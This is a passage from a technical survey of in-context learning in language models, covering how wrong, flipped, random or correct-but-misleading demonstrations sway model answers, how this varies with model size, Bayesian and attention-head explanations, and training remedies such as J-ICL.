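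Adding more examples without changing the pattern gave mixed results. Tang and colleagues found that the planted sentence generally did less damage as they went from two demonstrations to eight. Schoch and Ji found that the length bias usually began at around eight examples and strengthened as they added more. The results might differ because an odd sentence is easy to notice in one example, while a difference in length becomes clear only across several. Choosing the demonstrations that gave the best accuracy on ordinary items didn't help against the planted sentence.

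Another method, calibration, corrects a model's general preference for one label. The user replaces the query with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. Suppose the model gives "positive" 80% and "negative" 20% for "N/A", then 70% and 30% for a real review. A simple correction divides each label's probability for the review by its probability for "N/A". This gives 0.875 for "positive" and 1.5 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative".

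Calibration worked unevenly against Liu's one-label prompts. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, it raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on arithmetic and from 0% to 60% on telling cats from dogs, but left it at 0% on negation. Calibration also seems poorly suited to a planted word, because a neutral query without that word wouldn't show what the model had learned from the word.

Chua and colleagues' training against suggested answers reduced the effect of the black square as well as that of Hindsight Neglect. GPT-3.5's rate of following the square fell from 64.2% to 33.7%, compared with 46.7% after ordinary further training. The model's accuracy on the marked questions rose from 28.2% to 41.4%, still well below the 61.7% it had originally scored on questions without any misleading cue.

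Song and colleagues also describe attempts to switch off the parts of a network that respond to a shortcut. Switching off a part can also remove useful knowledge, because the same part may respond to several unrelated things.

Most of these remedies require someone to know what the shortcut is. Tang and colleagues tried to find shortcuts by hiding each word in the prompt in turn and measuring how the model's predictions changed. The planted word had an unusually large effect. With a natural pattern, though, a person would still have to decide whether an influential word was a shortcut or a legitimate clue to the answer.

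## Are larger models more swayed by examples that are wrong?

Wrong examples test how far a model will follow its prompt when the prompt conflicts with what it knows. If a model sees ten correctly labelled reviews and then labels an eleventh correctly, it may have learned from the ten, or it may already have known how to recognise a bad review. If the ten labels are wrong, the answer that fits the examples differs from the one that fits the model's own knowledge, so we can tell which the model followed. If larger models follow the prompt further, they might also be quicker to pick up an accidental pattern in correct examples.

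Researchers have changed the labels in several ways. Suppose the query is "A dull, endless film":

| Labels in the demonstrations | Answer from the model's knowledge | Answer from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Negative | Negative |
| Random | Negative | None in particular |
| Flipped (good reviews are "negative", bad ones "positive") | Negative | Positive |
| Unrelated (good reviews are "foo", bad ones "bar") | None | Bar |

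### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones and found that performance barely fell. They tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Performance dropped by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

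The demonstrations still helped, so they must have supplied something besides the link between inputs and labels. Min and colleagues found that demonstrations show the model which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format an answer. Replacing the inputs in the demonstrations with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of their setups.

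Random labels are a mild test, though, because with two labels about half are right by chance, and the wrong ones don't point to any other rule. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, a 2022 reply, also showed that averages hid large differences between tasks. On one hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Across 17 datasets, the paper estimates that accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels that became wrong, or about 31 points if all of them did. The tasks on which labels seemed not to matter were mostly ones the models could barely do.

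The same study compared five models from 1.5 to 175 billion parameters. Sensitivity to wrong labels rose with size up to 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, although accuracy with correct labels kept improving.

### Flipped labels

Flipping every label is a harder test because the examples then consistently support a different rule. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations of each label and flipped the labels on a growing share of them, leaving the test labels unchanged. A model that ignored the examples would keep its usual accuracy, while one that followed them would fall below 50%.

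Small models' accuracy barely changed when the labels in the examples were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped, so 77.5% of its answers matched the flipped labels. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, didn't fall below chance at any size.

Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with size, but some of their evidence is weak. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of text-davinci-002. The accuracy of the largest base GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance, and the researchers classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes the argument partly circular. The PaLM models are a better comparison because they differ only in size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context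 Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment on other model families, with and without instruction tuning, and larger models were again more affected.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also tried unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar". Small models did much worse than with ordinary labels, while large ones did only slightly worse. On one task, judging whether one sentence implies another, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion.

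This result may be more relevant to correct but misleading examples than the flipped-label result, because nothing in the prompt is wrong. The labels have no familiar meaning that could conflict with the examples, and larger models learned more from the pairs of inputs and labels. The same ability could help a model find the intended rule or another rule that also fits the examples.

Instruction tuning apparently improved the models' ability to learn from examples but increased their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more. When the labels were unrelated to the task, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM model with 8 billion parameters beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points. However, the Flan-PaLM models were less likely than the PaLM models to follow flipped labels.

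### An ability or a failure?

Jerry Wei and colleagues describe following flipped labels as an ability, a kind of symbolic reasoning. It could be useful wherever a familiar word has an unusual meaning, as in medical records, where a "positive" result is often bad news.

In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to strengthen this ability by training Flan-PaLM on prompts with arbitrary labels, which forced it to rely on the examples. They then flipped the labels of both the examples and the test items, so a model that followed the examples scored as correct. Accuracy rose by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion, but average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing.

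Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, treat the same behaviour as a failure, which they call harmful imitation. In their example, an inexperienced programmer's prompt contains insecure code, and a coding model that imitates it will write more insecure code.

The same answers would count as right under one view and wrong under the other. A prompt full of flipped labels doesn't show whether its author made a mistake or changed the definition, so here too, whether a model has been "misled" depends on what the author meant.

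### How complete is the switch?

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagreed with both earlier findings. They tested Meta's Llama models and the Falcon family with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. They also looked at the probability a model gave to each label, which can change a lot before its top answer changes.

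Measured this way, random labels did make predictions worse. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on film reviews, the average log-likelihood of the correct label fell by 0.51, so the label's typical probability dropped to about 60% of its previous value (e^−0.51). The drop was often greater in larger models. On hate speech, the log-likelihood fell by 0.18 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 0.24 for the 13-billion and 0.34 for the 70-billion. On financial news, however, it fell by 0.57 for both the smallest and largest models.

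Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. Accuracy is a coarse measure, 16 demonstrations may be too few, only one model in the earlier study had more than 20 billion parameters, and some of the tasks may have been too hard for the models.

Flipping the labels changed the models' answers, including those of small models. But the models were less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding examples eventually stopped narrowing this gap in certainty. Telling the models about the flip helped only at first. Kossen and colleagues therefore reject the claim that large models can fully override what they learned in training.

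Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of overriding. Jerry Wei and colleagues asked whether most of a model's answers flipped. Kossen and colleagues asked whether the model became as sure of the new labels as it had been of the old ones, a much stricter test that a model could easily fail even if most of its answers flipped. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also found that models struggled with flipped labels when the examples were only in the prompt, and that training on examples worked much better.

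Flipped labels also affect later small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on film reviews. The model scored 92.5% with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, even though the prompt told it to classify the sentiment. Its accuracy fell to about chance, but it didn't reliably adopt the flipped rule. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with about 1.3 billion parameters could learn flipped labels on some tasks. If this behaviour has a minimum model size, that size varies by model family and task.

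In Halawi and colleagues' results, the effect of wrong labels doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Averaged over 14 datasets, wrong labels lowered scores by 12 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 28 for GPT-J with 6 billion, and 16 for a 20-billion-parameter model. The models come from different families, so other differences may have mattered more than size.

### Examples of a false theory

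Label experiments leave it unclear which answer the user wants. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tried to avoid this by asking about the real world. Their test, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 questions in seven subjects, including physics, history and computer science. Each prompt presents a false theory with worked examples that follow it consistently, then asks a question whose true answer differs from the one the theory gives. Of the 700 theories, 200 are based on real pseudoscience from the internet.

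In one prompt, the user claims that the force on a moving object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time. The real formula uses the change in velocity:

| | Mass | Velocity | Time | False theory | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2 kg | 10 to 15 m/s | 5 s | 6 | 2 |
| Demonstration | 3 kg | 4 to 12 m/s | 6 s | 6 | 4 |
| Demonstration | 5 kg | 7 to 14 m/s | 2 s | 35 | 17.5 |
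| Query | 4 kg | 12 to 18 m/s | 3 s | 24 | 8 |

The demonstrations use the answers from the "False theory" column. The query asks for the object's actual average net force, so the right answer is 8. A model that answers 24 has correctly inferred the false theory but used it where it doesn't apply.

The main measure is the Reality Rate, R / (R + C), where R is the number of answers that match reality and C is the number that match the false theory. The rate excludes answers that match neither.

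Li and colleagues tested base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They also measured ordinary in-context learning with a separate test, ICLEval:

| Qwen3 model | ICLEval | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 44.85% | 27.58% |
| 4 billion | 67.21% | 27.66% |
| 8 billion | 69.66% | 27.51% |
| 14 billion | 72.25% | 24.12% |

The paper describes this as an overall inverse-scaling trend, but the Reality Rate was flat up to 8 billion parameters and fell only with the 14-billion-parameter model, by about 3.5 points. That drop could be partly noise, because each theory appears in five similar questions, and a model misled by one version will often be misled by the others. The clearer finding is that ordinary in-context learning improved greatly while resistance to false examples did not improve.

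The rate also doesn't show how often the models gave each kind of answer. Between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched reality rose from 20.6% to 23.1%, and the share that matched the false theory rose from 53.9% to 60.7%. The larger model was better at producing both kinds of answer but favored the false theory to the same degree.

Leading models from 2026 varied widely:

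| Model | Matched reality | Matched the false theory | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57% | 40.43% | 55.08% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31% | 49.71% | 44.78% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17% | 53.23% | 42.39% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37% | 54.51% | 40.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40% | 56.54% | 37.13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86% | 81.94% | 13.56% |

All of these except Gemini did better than the Qwen3 base models. Most are probably much larger, so the comparison is no evidence that size makes the problem worse, but they have also had far more training of other kinds. Their scores are still low for this generation, since reasoning models from 2025 were already nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect.

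A program classifies each response by the answer it settles on, and it may slightly undercount the real answer when a response mentions both. In a check of 100 such responses, the program matched human judges on all 43 that ended with the false theory's answer, but on only 47 of the 54 that ended with the real one.

### Were the examples to blame?

Li and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to find out what was misleading the Qwen3 models. Removing only the demonstrations raised the Reality Rate by an average of 29.83 points, removing only the user's statement of the theory raised it by 7.53, and removing both raised it by 43.82. The demonstrations therefore misled the models much more than the user's statement did.

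The models started at around 27%, so removing both would bring them to only about 70%. Even with nothing misleading in the prompt, they apparently gave the false theory's answer fairly often. Some of the theories may match mistakes the models already tend to make.

The researchers then searched the last third of the 4-billion-parameter model's layers for individual neurons behind the effect. They looked for neurons that became more active when the prompt included demonstrations and that pushed the output towards the false answer. On 209 theories they hadn't used in the search, they reset these neurons to their values without demonstrations.

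Resetting 50 neurons shifted the model's raw scores towards the real answer by only 0.069, which raises the odds of the real answer over the false one by about 7% (e^0.069 ≈ 1.07). Resetting randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. The effect for a set of 20 neurons was 0.047, with a standard error of 0.035, so it could easily be chance. At most, these neurons account for a small part of the behaviour.

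Halawi and colleagues had found a stronger effect in the later layers of older models. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or wrong, but in later layers it differed sharply. They traced much of the difference to attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads copied wrong labels from similar examples. Removing five of them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap and caused almost no loss of accuracy when the examples were correct.

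### What should the model have answered?

The prompts in FakeContext-Bench never state that a theory is false, so the model has to infer this from cues such as the user's statement "I have developed my own mechanics" and the word "actual" in the query. But in the same prompt, the user also says that the theory applies to real objects and gives three worked answers that show what kind of answer is expected.

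An assistant helping someone with a real physics problem should answer 8, or at least point out the mistake, but someone continuing the user's notes would write 24. The comparison of sizes used only base models, which learn only to continue text, so 24 may be a reasonable prediction for them. People raised a similar objection about Hindsight Neglect, although the query here is much more explicit.

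False examples also differ from correct but misleading ones because a model can use knowledge of physics to detect that the demonstrations are wrong, while the film and restaurant reviews contain no mistakes. A model could therefore become very good at rejecting false theories and still choose the wrong rule when two rules fit the examples.

### Training models to judge whether a rule applies

Li and colleagues also developed a training method called Jurisdiction In-Context Learning, or J-ICL. It uses pairs of prompts that end with the same query. In one pair, the query asks how many times the letter "a" appears in a sentence, and the right answer is 6:

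- In the first prompt, the demonstrations count letters correctly, and the prompt says to use the same rule.
- In the second, the demonstrations add one to every count. The prompt explains that this is a private proposal and asks for the ordinary count.

The model learns to answer 6 both times. In other pairs, the false rule still does not apply, but the rule, its examples or the wording around it changes. The training rewards only the final answer, so the model never gets a label for whether the rule applies.

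The researchers compared J-ICL with symbol tuning and with MetaICL, which trains models on many tasks in few-shot form. These are the Reality Rates:

| Model | Before training | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 27.66% | 22.89% | 26.40% | 27.43% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 27.51% | 24.26% | 9.77% | 33.95% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 24.12% | 22.32% | 8.30% | 36.87% |
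| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20.50% | 4.28% | 20.25% | 43.33% |

J-ICL helped three of the four models and left the smallest about the same. It also raised every model's ICLEval score, by 5.84 points on average. The share of all answers that matched reality rose by an average of 9.20 points, but every model still chose the false theory's answer more often than the real one.

The training method changed how the Qwen3 models compared by size. After symbol tuning, the two larger models did far worse than the smallest, but after J-ICL, the Reality Rate rose with size. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that larger models may more thoroughly learn whatever behavior their training rewards.

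A model could also do well on this test by rejecting any rule that a prompt calls "private". To check, the researchers wrote prompts that said the rule applied, each in two versions, one calling the rule private and the other calling it official. The trained 8-billion-parameter model gave the same answer to both versions 96.77% of the time, so it wasn't just reacting to the word "private".

Doubling the learning rate on the smallest Qwen3 model raised its Reality Rate to 38.75% but lowered its ICLEval score from 73.14% to 65.29%, which is below the model's score before training.

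### Wrong answers and true but irrelevant facts

Wrong answers can sway a model even when they aren't presented as solved examples. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put incorrect answers to the same problem earlier in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own previous reply. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on maths and 40% on coding. Smaller models' performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

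*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares false information with true information that doesn't apply. A question might ask for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015. One passage correctly gives the figure for 2016 and another falsely gives that same figure for 2015, so both point to the same wrong answer.

The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using questions that each model could answer correctly without any passage. A true passage about the wrong year, place or subject led the models to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a false passage. When the prompt also included a passage with the right answer, these figures fell to 0.9% and 21.0%.

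These were passages rather than demonstrations, but the result suggests that true information can mislead a model, though it is much less persuasive than false information. In a separate task, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether the true passage applied to the question. The models correctly said it didn't in 62.4% of cases, but on those questions they still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when given only that passage.

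## Why does a model adopt the wrong rule, and how could size matter?

The experiments so far show which rule a model followed, but not why. Some researchers treat in-context learning as statistical inference, in which a model starts by assigning some rules a higher probability than others and the demonstrations change those probabilities. Others look inside the network for the parts that carry information from the demonstrations to the answer. Most of this work used wrong or ordinary examples, so applying it to correct but misleading ones requires some care.

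### Rules as competing explanations

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the text that models train on. A short biography, for example, tends to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model that recognizes what kind of document it is reading predicts the next word better, so training rewards this ability. The model uses the same ability on a few-shot prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it infers that the text pairs names with nationalities and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

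In this account, the model doesn't have to pick a single rule. Its prediction is an average over all the possible rules, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | rule, prompt) × p(rule | prompt)

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

p(rule | demonstrations) ∝ p(rule) × p(demonstrations | rule)

Here p(rule) is the prior, which is how probable the rule was before the model saw the prompt. The other factor is the likelihood, or how probable the demonstrations are if the rule is right. For an intended rule h₁ and a rival h₂, this gives:

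odds after the demonstrations = prior odds × p(demonstrations | h₁) / p(demonstrations | h₂)

Xie and colleagues write the weight of a wrong rule, relative to the right one, as its prior times exp(n × r), where n is the number of demonstrations and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If the wrong rule fits worse, r is negative and its weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. If both rules fit every demonstration equally well, r is 0 and exp(n × r) stays at 1, so the relative weight depends only on the prior, however many demonstrations there are.

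Xie and colleagues prove that the model ends up with the lowest possible error if each demonstration separates the right rule from all the others strongly enough to outweigh the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together, which ordinary documents rarely do. They also prove, under further assumptions, that longer demonstrations reduce the error even when some rules remain hard to tell apart, because such rules give similar answers. The second result assumes that the query comes from the same source as the demonstrations. It doesn't apply to a misleading prompt, where the query is a case on which the rules disagree.

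The prior in this account reflects how common each pattern was in the training text. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes another way to set a prior, called Solomonoff induction, which treats each explanation as a computer program and favours shorter programs. If priors come from text, a larger model may estimate more accurately which rules people usually mean. That would help when the prompt's author means the usual rule, but it would hurt on Hindsight Neglect, the task about bets, if people usually judge a bet by its result.

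### When one rule is easier to compute

The prior determines which rule the model adopts only if the model can compute both rules equally well. Otherwise, the easier rule can seem to fit the demonstrations better, even though both rules fit them perfectly.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Three models each start with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the intended rule and see ten demonstrations that fit both rules. "Reliability" is the probability that a model assigns to a rule's correct answer when it assumes that rule.

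| Model | Reliability, intended | Reliability, rival | Likelihood, intended | Likelihood, rival | Odds afterwards | Probability of the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 50% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4 to 1 for intended | 50% |
| Medium | 70% | 99% | 0.028 | 0.904 | 8 to 1 for rival | 9% |
| Large | 99% | 99% | 0.904 | 0.904 | 4 to 1 for intended | 79% |

The medium model gives each demonstrated answer a probability of 0.7 under the intended rule, so ten of them have a likelihood of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Under the rival rule, the likelihood is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, which is 32 times as high. Prior odds of 4 to 1 for the intended rule therefore become 8 to 1 against it. The last column averages over both rules, weighted by these new odds: (1/9 × 0.7) + (8/9 × 0.01) is about 0.09.

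The small model also ends with odds of 4 to 1 for the intended rule, but it can't compute either rule, so it guesses. The large model computes both well and ends at its prior odds. Accuracy therefore follows a U-shaped curve as size increases, although the prior is the same at every size. If a test counted only the more probable answer, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did, the curve would be steeper, with accuracy of about 50% for the small model, 0% for the medium one and 100% for the large one.

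This resembles Wei and colleagues' idea of an easy distractor task for PaLM, but it adds a reason why a model would prefer the easier task. A model that applies the intended rule unreliably assigns low probability to the correct demonstrations under that rule. In the illustration, the odds favour the intended rule again once the model applies it with more than about 86% reliability.

The account also predicts that more demonstrations will mislead the medium model more. With these numbers, the odds would still favour the intended rule by 1.4 to 1 after three demonstrations and would be about even after four. PaLM's results show little of this effect, since the 8-billion-parameter model did about as badly on Hindsight Neglect with three demonstrations as with ten. A prior that already favoured judging by the result would fit those scores better.

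A proper test would measure how well models of several sizes compute each rule when the prompt makes clear which one to use. Researchers could then check whether those measurements predict what each model does with an ambiguous prompt.

### What one clear example can do

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* uses prompts in which a single example settles the rule.

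If a prompt shows two copies of a symbol becoming four, the rule could be to add two or to double. An example in which three copies become six fits only doubling. The 2024 paper calls this kind of example an "aha example".

In the illustration, suppose an eleventh demonstration fits only the intended rule. The medium model gives the demonstration's answer a probability of 0.7 under the intended rule and 0.01 under the rival, so the odds shift by a factor of 70, from 8 to 1 for the rival to about 9 to 1 for the intended rule. The one clear example therefore outweighs the ten ambiguous ones, and the probability of the intended answer rises from 9% to 63%. It can't go above 70%, because the model gives the intended answer a probability of only 0.7 even when it applies the intended rule.

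The ambiguous examples still count, though. After twenty of them, the medium model's odds would be 256 to 1 for the rival rule, and a counterexample that cut those odds by a factor of 70 would still leave them at almost 4 to 1. This could explain why one counterexample among 21 solved bets barely helped PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model but did help the 62-billion-parameter one.

It doesn't explain every result. In Si and colleagues' punctuation test, text-davinci-002 kept following sentiment even after eight examples that contradicted that rule.

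### How closely do models follow Bayes' rule?

Xie and colleagues tested their account on small models trained on artificial text. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five underlying patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one pattern or when the prompt used a pattern that wasn't among the five.

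Larger models did better. On one version of the data, accuracy was 60.2% with 29 million parameters, 81.2% with 85 million and 84.7% with 115 million. The two larger models predicted ordinary training text equally well, so better general prediction doesn't explain the difference in accuracy between them. But an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 95.8% with only 28 million parameters. Xie and colleagues left the effect of size as an open question, and they didn't test prompts designed to fit two patterns.

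Later evidence is mixed. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar et al., 2024) found that high-capacity models closely matched the ideal Bayesian prediction on mathematical functions where the researchers could calculate it. The models departed from that prediction when they generalised to kinds of function they hadn't seen in training.

*AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate a requirement of Bayesian learning called the martingale property. If a model predicts an example and that prediction is added to the prompt, the model's next predictions shouldn't change on average, because its own prediction adds no new information.

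A model that makes the same choices as a Bayesian might arrive at them differently. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that many different sets of beliefs can lead to the same choice. The two-rule calculation is therefore best treated as a description of what a model might do, without assuming that the network contains anything like those odds.

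### Does it matter how much weight the prompt gets?

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Dalal and Misra (2024) also treat training as the prior and the prompt as evidence. They write that a model's size affects how efficiently and accurately it adjusts to new evidence, and they apply the idea to flipped and unrelated labels.

If larger models give the prompt more weight, that would help explain why flipped labels affect them more, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more vulnerable to correct but misleading examples. Flipped labels favor one rule over another, so giving them more weight changes the odds between the rules. When demonstrations fit both rules equally well, their likelihood ratio is 1, so giving them more weight leaves the odds unchanged.

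The extra weight would matter only if the model computed one rule better than the other. For the medium model in the illustration, counting each demonstration twice would raise the odds in favor of the rival rule from 8:1 to 256:1. Experiments with flipped labels alone therefore can't show that larger models are more easily misled by correct examples.

### Do larger models notice too much?

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi and colleagues offer another explanation: larger models use more features of the input, including useless ones. They prove this for two very simple networks.

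In one of them, the right answer is a weighted sum of the input's features, some of which vary much more than others. Shi and colleagues measure the network's size by r, the rank of a matrix in its attention layer, which limits how many features it can use. After ideal training, the network uses the r features that vary most and ignores the rest. With M demonstrations, its average squared error is roughly:

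error ≈ U + [(r + 1)S + rU + rσ²] / M

S is the strength of the signal in the features that the network uses, U is the strength of the signal in those it ignores, and σ² is the amount of noise in the labels. A larger network misses less of the signal, which lowers U, but the terms multiplied by r grow. The next table applies the formula to invented tasks with 16 demonstrations:

| Task | Error, r = 2 | Error, r = 8 |
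|---|---|---|
| Needs only the two strongest features; correct labels (S = 1) | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Same task; noisy labels (σ² = 1) | 0.31 | 1.06 |
| Also needs weaker features of equal total strength; correct labels | 1.31 | 1.13 |

In the top row, every label is correct, but the larger network's error is three times the smaller network's. With so few demonstrations, features unrelated to the answer will correlate slightly with it by chance, and the larger network uses them. This is a simple case of correct examples containing an accidental pattern. Ten times as many demonstrations would cut both errors to a tenth of their size.

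The theory doesn't explain the U-shaped curve on Hindsight Neglect. As r increases, the error can fall while the network adds useful features and then rise as it adds useless ones, but PaLM's accuracy got worse and then improved. The accidental patterns in the theory are also weak and random, so more demonstrations dilute them, whereas the pattern in Hindsight Neglect holds in every demonstration.

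The other network classifies whether two hidden features match, and its size is the number of attention heads. If two of eight features are important, the average squared magnitude of the irrelevant noise is half as large in the smaller network as in the larger one.

Shi and colleagues tested real models mainly with flipped labels. They also added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured how strongly Llama 2 models linked the label to each part of the text. The 13-billion-parameter model focused mostly on the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model focused on both the review and the added sentence. This result fits the theory, but the researchers measured attention, not answers, and the added sentence didn't predict the label. Neither experiment tested a rival rule that fits correct examples.

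### Copying from a similar example

A network can also use demonstrations much more simply, by finding one similar to the new input and copying its answer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, these heads make B more likely.

This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one adds information to each token about the token before it. The later one, the induction head, attends to the token that followed an earlier A, which is B, and raises the probability that B comes next.

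Some induction heads also match things that are similar but not identical. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers found one that could sort pairs of words. The prompt labelled a month and an animal 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. On problems like this, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the matching type, compared with about 25% if its attention were spread evenly over the four types.

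A small change to this prompt shows how copying could go wrong. Suppose the only demonstrations pair months with animals, labelled 0, and colours with fruits, labelled 3. The query "June cherry" has a month like the first group and a fruit like the second. A head that matches the first word would copy 0, while a head that matches the second would copy 3. The choice between the two rules then depends on which word the head matches.

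Hindsight Neglect has the same structure. A bad bet that happens to win resembles the losing bets in its odds and the winning bets in its result. Copying the answer from the losing bets gives N, which is correct, while copying it from the winning bets gives Y.

Olsson and colleagues didn't test conflicts like these. By removing attention heads, they showed that induction heads cause much of the in-context learning in small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses a design that could help researchers study such conflicts, because it separates answers that follow the rule from answers that copy the closest example's ending.

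### The pull of frequent and recent answers

Sometimes a model repeats an answer from the prompt regardless of the query. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that even with correctly labelled demonstrations, GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often in them or near the end of the prompt.

The latest answer could have a stronger influence. When the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was given three positive film reviews followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half were. Given four demonstrations of factual questions, it repeated one of the demonstrated answers 50.2% of the time, when it should have done so only 24.7% of the time.

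Reordering the same four reviews could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. A Bayesian learner that treated the reviews as independent evidence would make the same predictions whatever their order. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy could still vary a lot between prompts even in larger versions of GPT-3.

These biases differ from following a rival rule because they push every query towards the same label. If the right answers are evenly split, such a push can lower accuracy to 50%, but not to 20%. The model may still be able to distinguish the labels. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive, but raising the probability required to answer "positive" from 50% to 68% would have given it an accuracy of 94%.

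The biases are more relevant to Repetitive Algebra, where they pull in opposite directions.

The number of examples can also affect which task a model does. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested queries that needed two operations, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order. The prompts mixed examples of each operation alone with examples of both together. Models often did only one operation, and did so more often when the prompt included more examples of it. The paper suggests that a model may match the query to examples of any task, with a probability proportional to the number of examples of that task. Correct examples of a simpler task could therefore mislead a model by outnumbering the relevant ones.

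### Where wrong labels take effect

Halawi and colleagues traced the effect of wrong labels by reading a prediction from each layer of a network as if it were the last. In GPT-J, the predictions with correct and wrong demonstrations began to differ sharply between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

They then switched off every layer after the sixteenth. Average accuracy with wrong labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Switching off just the attention heads in those layers raised accuracy with wrong labels almost as much, to 47.6%, which suggests that the heads caused most of the accuracy loss in those layers.

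The attention heads responsible resemble induction heads that match by category. In a toy test, the demonstrations labeled vegetables as "sport". When the query was "beet", one of these heads attended to the labels of earlier vegetables and made "sport" more likely.

Stopping early helped in all 11 models the researchers tested, and the effect didn't seem to depend on size. Their comparison included four Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. These results don't support the idea that larger models are more easily misled because they copy more in their late layers.

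It's doubtful that the early layers would also resist correct but misleading examples. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", predictions read from an earlier layer were no longer more accurate than chance. The early layers apparently relied on the ordinary meanings of the labels, which don't help when the labels are 0 and 1.

All the misleading prompts in this study contained wrong labels. However, stopping at the layer where predictions diverged also improved accuracy on most datasets when the demonstrations were correct, so the late layers may do some harm even when there are no mistakes to copy.

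### From copying answers to representing the task

Larger models may rely less on copying. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task as a whole. If researchers record this output from a few-shot prompt and add it to the network while it processes a query without demonstrations, the model will often do the task.

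Yin and Steinhardt separately disabled induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, provided that the main function-vector heads were left alone. Disabling function-vector heads did much more harm, and the difference grew with model size. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

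*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that copying still mattered on artificial sequences. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance.
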